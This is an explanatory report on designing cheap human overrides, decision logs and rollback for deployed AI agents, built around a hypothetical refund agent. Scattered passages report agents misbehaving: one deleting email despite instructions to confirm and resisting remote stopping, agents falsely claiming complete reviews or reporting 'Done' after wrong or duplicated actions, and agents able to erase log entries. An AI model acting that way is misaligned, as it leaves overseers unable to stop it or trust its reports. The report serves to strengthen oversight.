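# Cheap, routine human overrides in deployed AI pipelines: how they are built and how often they are used

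## What a human override is and where it can act

A human override is an act by which a person stops, rejects, changes or reverses something that an automated system has decided or done. A driver overrides an automatic parking system by taking the wheel. A warehouse manager overrides purchasing software by cutting the quantity on an order before it goes to the supplier. Overrides matter more now that companies use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending email, moving money or changing records, and carries them out through other software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries contributed, says that agents take too many steps for people to approve each one. Designers who make overrides quick and easy hope that people will use them to correct individual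 bad decisions in ordinary work, not only to stop disasters.

### The pipeline and its override points

An AI pipeline consists of inputs, a model, a proposed action, checks, the commit and later effects, in that order. The commit is the moment the action takes effect outside the system that prepared it.

A hypothetical retailer's customer-service agent issues refunds, edits account records and emails customers. It makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. In one of these, a customer who bought a $40 lamp and a $200 chair writes that the lamp arrived broken. The inputs are the message, the order history and the refund policy. The model misreads the complaint as covering the whole order and proposes a $240 refund, a change to the account record that marks both items as returned, and a confirmation email. An automatic check passes the refund because it does not exceed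 what the customer paid. Three separate commits follow: the payment company accepts the refund, the database stores the new record and the mail server sends the message. The later effects are that the money reaches the customer's bank and warehouse staff expect a chair that the customer is not sending back.

A clerk at the retailer could step in at five points along this chain.

The earliest override is to reject the proposal before the commit. Nothing has left the company yet, and the customer loses only some time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary computer software, describes two ways for a person to intervene at this point: previewing the whole plan before anything consequential happens, and confirming individual steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or unusual.

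An override's effect depends largely on what happens if the clerk does nothing. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on a ten-level scale, which Shneiderman (2020) reprints in order to criticise in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. If the refund agent moves from level 5 to level 6, 9,900 good decisions a day no longer wait for a clerk's approval, but the $240 also goes out unless someone objects in time. Shneiderman objects that the scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a designer can aim for a lot of both. The refund agent could run all day without approvals and still leave the clerks in charge, but only if they can meet the demanding condition of finding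 the bad decisions and doing something about them.

The clerk could also edit the proposal, changing $240 to $40 and letting it proceed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes software from LangChain, a maker of tools for building agents, that lets a person approve, edit or reject each call the agent makes to another program. A person can also change the inputs. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) gives the example of a driver who stands between a self-parking car and a tree, so that the sensors register an obstacle and the car turns sooner. Similarly, the clerk could note on the order that the chair arrived intact and run the agent again. This takes more thought than typing "40", but it should also correct the account record and the email.

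Suppose instead that the clerk notices the mistake mid-task, when the agent has changed the account record but not yet sent the money. The clerk can pause the agent, redirect it or take over. Any of these leaves a job half done, with an order marked as returned but no refund issued. A pause can also hold up work unrelated to the mistake. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that software trace which planned actions depend on the one a person is holding, and suspend only those. The confirmation email would wait for the refund, while an unrelated change of postal address went ahead. The paper proposes this partly because a hold that blocks everything gives a company a motive to cut back on oversight.

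After the commit, the clerk can only try to undo the agent's three actions. The account edit is easy to reverse if someone kept the old version of the record. The clerk can't unsend the email and can only send a correction. The retailer can ask for the $200 back or charge the customer for the chair, and either would be a compensating action, which offsets the refund without restoring the earlier state. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* counts reversal as part of interruptibility, along with pausing, redirecting and stopping, and makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for reverting its effects. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases where an agent commits an irreversible action and asks afterwards.

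Finally, someone can switch the automation off: for this customer, for all refunds above $100, or for everything the agent does.

### Routine overrides and emergency stops

A routine override deals with one decision or one task in the course of ordinary work, and nobody declares an emergency. An emergency stop is rare and halts a whole system or a large part of it. The EU's AI Act requires both for the systems it classes as high-risk. The text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation, and, in a separate clause, to bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a "stop" button or something similar. (A refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class.)

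Stopping the retailer's agent and rejecting individual refunds are poor substitutes for each other. If the agent works around the clock, stopping it for an hour holds up about 417 decisions, of which roughly four would have been wrong, so it is a bad way to prevent one $200 overpayment. Stopping the agent makes sense if a faulty update has just pushed the error rate from 1% to 40%, because clerks rejecting refunds one by one could not keep up.

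Herrmann argues that people who have only an emergency stop tend not to use it. Stopping is disruptive and restarting is slow, so they let the process run or invent workarounds outside the system. Herrmann's example is the emergency brake assistant in trucks, which can brake needlessly when a car merges closely in front. Some drivers switch the assistant off where this happens and then forget to switch it back on. A better button would suspend the assistant for a set time, then turn it back on and signal that it was active again. The argument is plausible, but it rests on cases and reasoning. Herrmann says that systematically designed interfaces of this kind do not yet exist, which makes the idea hard to test.

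There is also no sharp line between the two kinds of override. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes an IBM framework with a "containment ladder", in which operators first slow down the agent's calls to other programs, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and only in critical cases use a kill switch, which disables the agent entirely. Pausing all refunds over $100 for an afternoon would fall somewhere in the middle.

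Herrmann separates an intervention, which affects one case or a limited period, from a reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. When people keep making the same correction, the system should be reconfigured. If clerks keep reducing refunds on orders with several items, for example, the retailer should fix how the agent reads those orders. The overrides are evidence of the fault, provided somebody recorded them.

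### Overriding an action and overriding a warning

People use "override" both for stopping an action the machine was about to take and for allowing one it was holding back. The clerk does the first by blocking the $240 refund. The clerk does the second if a fraud check holds a different refund, because the customer has made three claims this month, and the clerk presses "release anyway". Making it easy to block actions helps the clerk catch errors, but doing the same for releases may weaken a protection.

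Shneiderman's examples from transport show that overriding a machine can be too hard or too easy. Boeing left MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the 737 MAX, out of the user manual, and pilots had no training in switching to manual override, which made overriding the system much too hard. Tesla's designers let drivers ignore warnings to pay attention to the road. In some settings engineers remove the choice altogether, as with ignition locks that keep a car from starting when the driver's breath contains too much alcohol.

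Hospitals have measured the second kind of override. Prescribing software raises an alert when a doctor's order conflicts with a rule, and the doctor can often dismiss it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a specialist hospital whose system had three levels of alert. The system intercepted the prescription in 97% of 3,427 mandatory alerts, 54% of 68,341 warnings and 1% of 52,146 reminders, so the reminders gave little protection. The gaps between levels overstate the effect of the alert's design alone, because the level depended on the type of error, and doctors may have passed over reminders partly because less was at stake.

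*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts, and describes how frequent false alerts can make dismissing them a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm. But a high override rate does not mean that users disagreed with most of the alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or 60%. The software counted putting off a decision as an override, and in 650 of the 742 cases the reason users chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

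A useful way to classify overrides is by whether they prevent a risky step or permit one, whatever form the automation takes. A truck's emergency brake takes an action and a medical alert only gives a warning, but a driver who disables the brake and a doctor who dismisses the alert both give up protection. On the clerk's screen, this distinction argues for a single click to reject a refund and a slower process, perhaps requiring a written reason or a second person, to release one that the fraud check has held.

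### What an override costs

Override cost is everything the person and the organisation give up by overriding. It has six parts: noticing that something is wrong, understanding it, reaching the control, carrying out the override, repairing side effects and justifying the override to others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of what human oversight needs to work. Overseers must have the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the effort, expense and reputational risk of intervening must be bearable.

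For the refund agent, noticing errors is likely to take the most time. If clerks spent 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 daily decisions, they would need about 83 hours a day, more than ten full working shifts. They would find one error per 50 minutes of reading, if they never missed one. Clicking to reject a refund takes a second or two, so a faster button would save almost no time. A good filter that showed clerks only the 500 most doubtful decisions could save most of the reading.

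The clerk next has to understand the case, which means opening the customer's message and seeing that it mentions only the lamp. A clerk who misreads the case may refuse money that the customer is owed. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers' beliefs and biases shape how they interpret the signs, as does the trouble they expect from stepping in. Someone who expects trouble may need more evidence before concluding that anything is wrong.

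A person can use an override only if they can reach its control. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting Yue's email anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Yue had to run to the computer that hosted the agent, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the deletions stopped only when Yue killed all the processes on that machine. Yue had already noticed and understood the problem, but had no stop control within reach that worked without the agent's cooperation.

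Some overrides take more effort than others. Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by how much planning they require. Rejecting or delaying a single decision is at the bottom, changing the data or rules behind one case is higher, and making changes that affect several connected processes at once is at the top. The ranking comes from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions. Herrmann has not tested it on users, but it fits the refund case well enough. The clerk can reject the $240 refund without any planning, but raising the fraud threshold for every order with several items requires guessing how the change will affect customers the clerk has never dealt with.

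Before a decision is committed, there is little or nothing to repair, but the clerk has to find the bad decision among a hundred. A week later, the clerk may learn of the error with almost no effort, because the warehouse calls to ask about the missing chair. Repair then means recovering $200, restoring a record and apologising to a customer who did nothing wrong. Moving the override point along the pipeline mostly trades the difficulty of finding errors against the difficulty of repairing them, and which way to move it depends on how much harm the average error does.

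The last part, justification, is the easiest to overlook. If a clerk lets a bad refund through, the mistake is the agent's, but a clerk who blocks a good one is responsible for the mistake and may have to explain it to a supervisor and an angry customer. Software can shorten the explanation, as the blood-pressure alert did by offering a list of reasons, but it cannot provide the organisation's backing. Herrmann expects that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or encourages that decision. If the retailer measures its clerks by cases closed per hour, every override counts against them, even if the button is quick to use.

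## When an override is worth its cost

A clerk who doubts a refund has to weigh the effort of overriding it against the money an override might save. A faint suspicion justifies rejecting a refund if doing so takes almost no effort, but not if it takes an afternoon. Simple algebra gives the level of suspicion at which an override becomes worthwhile.

### The override threshold

Suppose the clerk thinks a refund is wrong with probability q. If it is wrong and goes through, the retailer loses L. An override saves a fraction r of that loss, which is all of it if the money has not left yet and perhaps half if the customer already has it. The override costs c in time, delay and explanation, whether or not the clerk is right. Overriding a correct refund costs an extra f, because someone has to apologise and issue it again.

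The expected saving is q × r × L. The expected cost is c, plus f multiplied by the probability that the refund was correct. Overriding therefore pays when

q × r × L > c + (1 − q) × f

Collecting the terms in q on the left gives q × (r × L + f) > c + f, so the threshold is

q* = (c + f) / (r × L + f)

For the customer with the broken lamp, L is $200, the price of the chair that the agent should not have refunded. The clerk catches the refund before the commit, so r is 1. Let f be $5. If the override costs $1, the threshold is 6/205, or about 3%. It is sensible for a clerk to reject refunds at that threshold, even though this stops about 33 good ones for every bad one. If the override costs $15, because it takes a form and a supervisor's signature, the threshold is about 10%. At $100 it is about 51%, so the clerk should let through a refund that has a 50% chance of being wrong.

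If c is greater than r × L, the threshold is above 100%, so an override isn't worth its cost even when the clerk is certain of the error. When overrides are cheap, f matters more than c. Cutting c from $1 to nothing lowers the threshold only from 2.9% to 2.4%, while cutting f from $5 to $1 instead lowers it to 1%.

### Whether to look at all

Clerks find most suspicious cases by reading them, which also costs money. Suppose again that 1% of refunds are wrong, and that a check catches 80% of the wrong ones and never flags a good one. One check in 125 then leads to an override, which saves $200 minus the cost of overriding. Before the cost of reading, the average saving per check is $1.59 if an override costs $1, and $0.80 if it costs $100.

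Now let the check itself cost $1, which buys two minutes from a clerk who costs the retailer $30 an hour. Checking is worthwhile with the $1 override and a waste of money with the $100 one. The break-even point is an override cost of $75. Above that, clerks should stop reading, so costly overrides also discourage inspection, and the retailer stops learning how often its agent is wrong. If p is the share of decisions that are wrong, d the share of errors that a check catches and k the cost of a check, looking pays when

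p × d × (r × L − c) > k

False alarms make this harder to satisfy. If a check also casts doubt on 5% of the good refunds, only 14% of the doubtful refunds are actually wrong. That is still above the thresholds for the $1 and $15 overrides, so the clerk should still reject the doubtful refunds, but the average check now gains $1.30 with the $1 override and $0.49 with the $15 one. It is far below the threshold for the $100 override, so there the clerk should let every doubtful refund through, and the check gains nothing.

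The assumption of 80% detection may be generous. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points to evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so a more accurate system can cost more to check. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) fitted a model of checking to one clinician's diagnoses and inferred that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. At that rate, the average refund check would gain less than 20 cents. The 9% estimate is very fragile, though, because it depends on a difference of one case. The accuracy percentages behind it correspond to 14 correct cases out of 38 for the AI alone and 15 for the clinician using it.

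If a filter picks out the 500 most doubtful refunds of the day, and these contain 50 of the 100 errors, checking one of them gains about $16 with the $1 override. Checking one of the other 9,500 gains 84 cents, which is less than the check costs. The same arithmetic also supports an emergency stop. After the faulty update that makes 40% of refunds wrong, rejecting every refund unread gains about $76 per refund, compared with $63 for checking first, because the check misses a fifth of the errors.

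### How design changes the thresholds

Engineers can change each of these variables. The table uses hypothetical amounts and starts from a refund that has already gone out. An override costs $15 and recovers half the loss, a mistaken override costs a further $5, and a check costs $1 and catches 80% of errors with no false alarms. Each later row shows one improvement.

| Design | What changes | Override if the chance of error exceeds | Look if the error rate exceeds |
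|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 19% | 1.5% |
| Decision log | k falls from $1 to $0.25 | 19% | 0.4% |
| Staged commit | r rises from 0.5 to 1 | 10% | 0.7% |
| Undo | r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, f falls from $5 to $1 | 9% | 0.8% |
| Better controls | c falls from $15 to $1 | 6% | 1.3% |

Better controls help most when a clerk already suspects an error and least when the clerk is deciding whether to look for one. With 1% of refunds wrong, looking costs more than it saves, even after the retailer installs a better override button. How much better controls affect the decision to look depends on what an override cost originally. If it had cost $90, the error rate would have had to reach 12.5% to justify looking, and better controls would have lowered that threshold to 1.3%.

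A staged commit raises r because the clerk can step in before most of the harm is done. Undo raises r for late overrides, and it lowers f because a clerk who wrongly reversed a good decision can restore it.

A decision log makes an agent's work easier to review by showing what the agent read and what it changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states the aim as "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance" and describes a website where each piece of an agent's work arrives as a diff, which shows exactly what would change. On this account, a reviewer who skims the diff is weighing effort against benefit, and skimming can be rational when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote.

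Reviewers can also use evidence about the agent's confidence to decide what to skip. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimated the share of an AI tool's output that a reviewer in a regulated firm would have to check. With a plain tool the share was 100%, because nothing distinguished safe outputs from risky ones. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work as well reduced the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long, and was the only approach that exceeded the error limit.

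### Where the threshold comes from

Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The single treatment threshold dates from 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If the override is the treatment and the agent's error is the disease, then B is r × L − c and H is c + f. Substituting these gives the formula for q*.

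*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the choice of whether to run a test first. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. If checking a refund costs $1, overriding it costs $1, and there are no false alarms, the thresholds are error rates of about 0.6% and 11%, and clerks should read refunds when the error rate falls between them. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* makes the point that a test is worth doing only if its result may change the decision. This is why checking was useless when an override cost $100 and only 14% of the doubtful refunds were wrong.

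*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment. Horvitz's rule was to choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so it is the best choice in a middle range of probabilities. LookOut should need more certainty before opening a calendar window when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted window is worse then.

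Horvitz also recommended making it easy to terminate a service or reject a bad guess. Under the expected-utility rule, this reduces the harm of a wrong action, so the software should act at a lower probability of being right. A retailer that makes overrides easier therefore has a reason to let its agent act on weaker evidence, and its clerks could face more errors.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models whether a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to decide. It aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. Suppose it gives the action a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because a rational human will allow the good action and stop the bad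 one, so the robot has a reason to let the human decide. That reason is weaker if the human makes mistakes. The paper's example is a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The basic game also assumes that the human loses nothing by being interrupted, working out what the action is worth, or pressing the switch. If being asked reduced the human's payoff by 6, waiting would be worth only 3, and the robot should act at once.

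Later models add these costs. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets an agent choose between acting and asking while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing, and it assigns a cost to the interaction. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) derives the override threshold above for the case where an override prevents the whole loss. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the rack is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to fail. Overriding has no direct cost, but stopping a good grab forfeits the 430, so the threshold is 430/1,270, or about 34%. The operator puts the chance of failure at 30% and lets the robot proceed, although the robot's sensors have already detected the failing bracket. If the operator knew that the robot asked only when it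 had found a hazard, the question alone would justify an override, but it would give no such warning if the robot asked about every grab.

### What the formula leaves out

In the refund example, L is the retailer's loss, but the clerk decides whether to override. If the clerk feels only 5% of that loss, L is $10 for the clerk. With a $1 override and f still at $5, the clerk's threshold is 40%, while the retailer would want it to be 3%. Huang and colleagues show that rational, unbiased workers may stop verifying when checking takes more effort than it is worth to them, even though the institution bears a larger loss. A small difference in a worker's ability to catch errors can make the difference between careful checking and none.

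Paying clerks for accuracy helps less as the agent improves. If a check costs a clerk $1 and catches 80% of errors, then at a 1% error rate checking is worthwhile only if each wrong refund would reduce the clerk's pay by at least $125. At a 0.1% error rate, the reduction would have to be at least $1,250. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding the checking itself where an employer can observe it, which in their model leads more workers to check.

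Any figure for f that the retailer takes from its accounts also omits blame. If blocking a good refund earns a reprimand that the clerk would pay $50 to avoid, f rises from $5 to $55 and the threshold for a $1 override from 3% to 22%.

Habit is harder to add, because the formula assumes that the clerk weighs each case. Someone who has approved 300 good refunds in a row may approve the next one without estimating q. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the calculated ones, and that researchers have responded with versions that include regret or how intuitive and deliberate thinking interact. A low measured override rate could therefore reflect an accurate agent, a burdensome override or a clerk who has stopped weighing each case.

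Finally, the clerk may misjudge how often the agent errs. Huang and colleagues find that overestimating an AI's accuracy makes workers delegate too much to it, while underestimating it makes them do more of the work themselves. If one refund in 100 is wrong but the clerk believes it is one in 1,000, the clerk will expect a check to gain 16 cents instead of $1.59 and will stop checking. The clerk then no longer sees the errors that would show the belief is wrong.

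## Decision logs that make a decision quick to check and reverse

In the refund calculation, a decision log cut the cost of a check to $0.25, or 30 seconds of a clerk's time. In that time, the clerk has to find out what the agent did and judge whether it was right. The clerk also needs to know what can still be undone, how, and for how long. An auditor who opens the same case six months later doesn't need that last information, and can spend an afternoon finding out what happened and who was responsible.

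### One entry, field by field

Here is a full entry for the customer with the broken lamp, with invented identifiers and times.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and task | Decision D-4821, part of task T-977, 14:02 |
| Inputs and versions | Customer message M-310; order 7741, version 3; refund policy, version 12 |
| Model and rules | Refund model, version 5; amount check passed ($240 paid, $240 refunded) |
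| Proposed action | Refund $240; mark lamp and chair as returned; email the customer |
| Executed action | Same as proposed |
| Affected objects | Refund R-615; order 7741, now version 4; email E-902 |
| Saved earlier state | Order 7741, version 3 |
| Reversal and deadline | Refund: cancel in the payment dashboard by 14:32, afterwards ask the customer for $200. Order: restore version 3 if version 4 is still current. Email: no reversal, send a correction |
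| Who may reverse | Any refund clerk until 14:32, then a supervisor |
| Idempotency key | Order 7741, complaint M-310 |

An auditor could work from only the rows down to "Executed action". A clerk who opens the entry at 14:20 sees that the message mentions only the lamp, but the agent refunded the chair too. The clerk cancels the refund first, because only that step has a deadline, and issues a new one for $40. Version 4 of the order is still current, so the clerk restores version 3 and marks the lamp as refunded. If the warehouse had edited the order at 14:10, restoring version 3 would also have erased that edit. After the clerk sends a corrected email, the software records the override as a new entry that names the clerk, gives the reason and refers to D-4821.

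The half-hour deadline comes from the rules of Stripe, a large payment company. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a business can cancel an eligible card refund within 30 minutes, and only by hand in Stripe's web dashboard. Programs can also send a cancel command, but Stripe's *Cancel a refund* limits it to refunds that are waiting for the customer to do something, such as supply bank details. If the clerk's "undo" button sent that command, it would fail on card refunds.

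Engineers therefore have to work out the reversal row in advance for each type of action, and a tool's own label may not be a reliable guide. Many agents reach their tools through a standard called MCP, which lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated how reversible such tools are, and the makers' labels implied a different rating for 118 of 481 comparable tools. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the ratings, since an AI-assisted reviewer agreed with only 75 of 148 ratings.

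### Append-only logs and event sourcing

An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, so a clerk's correction is kept alongside the original mistake. Event sourcing goes further and stores every change as an event, so software can rebuild the records from the events. In *Event Sourcing*, Fowler (2005) describes doing this by starting from a blank state and applying the events in order up to any chosen moment.

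The wording of an event affects whether anyone can reverse it. "Add $10 to the account" is easy to reverse by subtracting $10, but "Set the account to $110" is reversible only if the event also stores the old balance.

Rebuilding is most useful when a mistake has spread to other systems. Suppose the chair was wrongly marked as returned, and the stock software then listed it for sale again. Restoring the order alone would leave the stock count one chair too high. With event sourcing, the retailer can replace the faulty event and rerun the later ones, which also corrects the stock count.

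But the rerun must not send a second refund. Fowler's solution is a gateway, a component that handles all outside traffic and holds messages back during a replay. It may also have to store past responses, because replaying a 5 December event on 20 December requires the exchange rate from 5 December. Storing responses matters more with language models, since a model can answer the same question differently the second time. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes agent software that stores and reuses model and tool responses, so a replay makes no new model calls.

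Event sourcing adds little delay. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports that its toolkit for building agents saves an event in less than a millisecond and recovers from a crash in less than 20. But the refund desk may not need full event sourcing. Fowler concedes that many programmers find it awkward, and arc42's *Event Sourcing* notes that a plain audit log takes less work if the history is needed only for compliance. Saving the old version of each record before changing it would have been enough for the clerk at 14:20.

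### Linking actions and stopping repeats

The refund, the order and the email sit in three systems, each with its own numbering. The task identifier T-977 links them if the agent's software attaches it to every request and each system stores it. Stripe lets a business add its own metadata to a refund. The clerk needs to get from the decision to its effects, and a warehouse worker who is missing a chair needs to get from the order back to the decision.

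Requests can also fail halfway. Suppose the agent sends a correct $40 refund and the connection drops before the answer arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may get $80. Stripe refuses refunds that exceed the original charge, but $80 is less than the $240 charge. To prevent the second payment, the sender attaches a unique idempotency key to the request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves the first result under that key and returns it if the request comes again. Reusing the key with a different amount produces an error, so a clerk who corrects a refund from $240 to $40 through the retailer's software needs a new key. Stripe can delete keys after 24 hours, and a request that reuses a deleted key starts a new refund. If the agent might retry a refund that a clerk cancelled two days ago, the retailer has to block it another way.

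A key prevents a repeated action only if the retry uses the same key, and models are bad at this. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined recorded runs, mostly in a simulated shopping app, in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes. It estimates that 25% of the agents' recoveries did harm (95% interval 16% to 34%), and two thirds of the harmful ones repeated something that had already worked. Almost all the runs came from old or small models, so the best current ones may do better. In a pilot on 17 cases, a small model supplied the keys. Harm did not noticeably fall, because the model gave repeated actions new keys.

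Software can instead compute the key from the content of the request. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, this would have matched every harmful step in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have matched steps that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after clearing it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds a time window to the key, which later lets through a legitimate repeat, but presumably also a late retry. *Mnemosyne* (2026) ties the key to the obligation, which is more promising. In its example, an agent tries to charge a hotel deposit twice by changing the payment company's key, and the software rejects the second charge because it is for the same deposit. The key in the refund entry follows this approach by naming the order and the complaint.

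Telling an agent to check before retrying does not always prevent duplicate actions. In a test from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post, and the request timed out. The agent looked through the published posts and then posted again. The first request took effect late, so the post appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed.

A key also doesn't show, after a crash, whether the first refund went out. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a test system at chosen points. The full system recorded each action in a ledger before sending it. When Xu removed the ledger and some related features, all 170 changes that reached the outside system lacked a record of completion. With the ledger but no follow-up query to the outside system, the outcome remained uncertain in all 100 crashes that occurred after a change. Clerks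 can't override a refund they have no record of, so the software should record each refund before sending the request and check with the payment company about any entry that never got an answer.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Agents also write summaries of their work, which are much quicker to read than a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared summaries with logs in a collection of 5,851 developers' sessions with coding agents. A summary mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of the rest was probably routine, such as opening files, but a reviewer who has only the summary cannot tell which omissions matter.

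Some summaries are also false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had agents built on twelve models review sets of files. In 68% of runs the agent did not look at every file, and in 80% of those runs its final response claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file. That study covered only file reviews, but users describe similar problems in ordinary work. Misreported actions make up about 10% of the cases in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures.

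*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong branch of a project and reported "Done". The tool that sent the changes could have recorded the branch, just as a payment tool records a $240 refund as $240 whatever the model writes about it. A model generates its summary as it generates any other text, and nothing forces the summary to match the model's actions. The same is true of its explanation of why it acted, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research in which models' stated reasoning diverged from the process that produced their answers.

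The agent's stated reason is still worth including in the entry, labeled as the agent's. A reason such as "Customer reports that the whole order arrived broken" would let the clerk spot the misreading right away.

### How decision logs fail

A tool's record covers only what passes through that tool. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an undo log that tracks only the file changes an agent makes with its own tools. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes a web agent whose history leaves out failed actions. That may suit the agent, but a reviewer would not learn, for example, that a refund failed twice before it went through. Gaps can also make it seem that nothing changed. Trofimov and Novikov at first classed seven episodes as harmless because their snapshots showed no change, but the agents had written to tables that the snapshots did not cover.

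Designers have to choose what happens when the log fails. In the coding tool with the undo log, the agent keeps working. Xu's system blocked any action from completing without evidence, and when Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. Stopping is probably better for refunds, since most customers can wait an hour for $40. A coding agent can more safely continue if version control provides a second record of the files.

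An agent that can edit its log can erase the record of a mistake, even just by tidying up files. *ESAA* (2026) prevents this by allowing the agent only to propose changes, which ordinary software then checks, applies and records. In *L3M* (2026), a single component outside the model adds numbered records to the log. Xu also links the entries with cryptographic codes, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain, although this does not stop someone who holds the secret key.

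The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied average about 65 tool calls each, so a complete log is longer than most reviewers will read. Only 0.3% of the calls matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, so listing those first would give reviewers a manageable place to start. But better displays may not solve the problem, because the paper cites user studies in which an interface designed for finding errors increased people's confidence more than their accuracy.

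Storing text costs little, and at 5 kilobytes per entry, 10,000 decisions a day come to about 18 gigabytes a year. Privacy is harder, because the entries point to or contain customers' messages and addresses. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues observe in *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey of agents that keep information between sessions, that data cannot be erased on request from a strictly append-only log. One solution is crypto-shredding, in which the retailer encrypts each customer's data under a separate key and destroys the key on request. arc42 recommends drills to confirm that the data is then unrecoverable everywhere, including in snapshots. Destroying the key also prevents the retailer from restoring the customer's saved earlier state.

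### How rare rollback is

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues sorted by operation, 269 cover retrieving stored information, but only 27 (6%) expose any rollback mechanism, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or what it costs. The 27 also cover three different abilities: reverting something the agent has stored, backing out of a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Only some of them would help with the $240. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably did not miss much of it. But they counted mainly research papers, and companies may have unpublished rollback features.

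The survey argues that nobody can roll an action back later, "even in principle", unless the software records at the time what the action changed and which stored information led to it. That is slightly too strong, because the retailer could find the refund in the payment company's records and ask the warehouse about the chair. But this might take an hour instead of 30 seconds, and if nobody saved version 3 of the order, the clerk would have to reconstruct it from emails and memory.

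### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the results.

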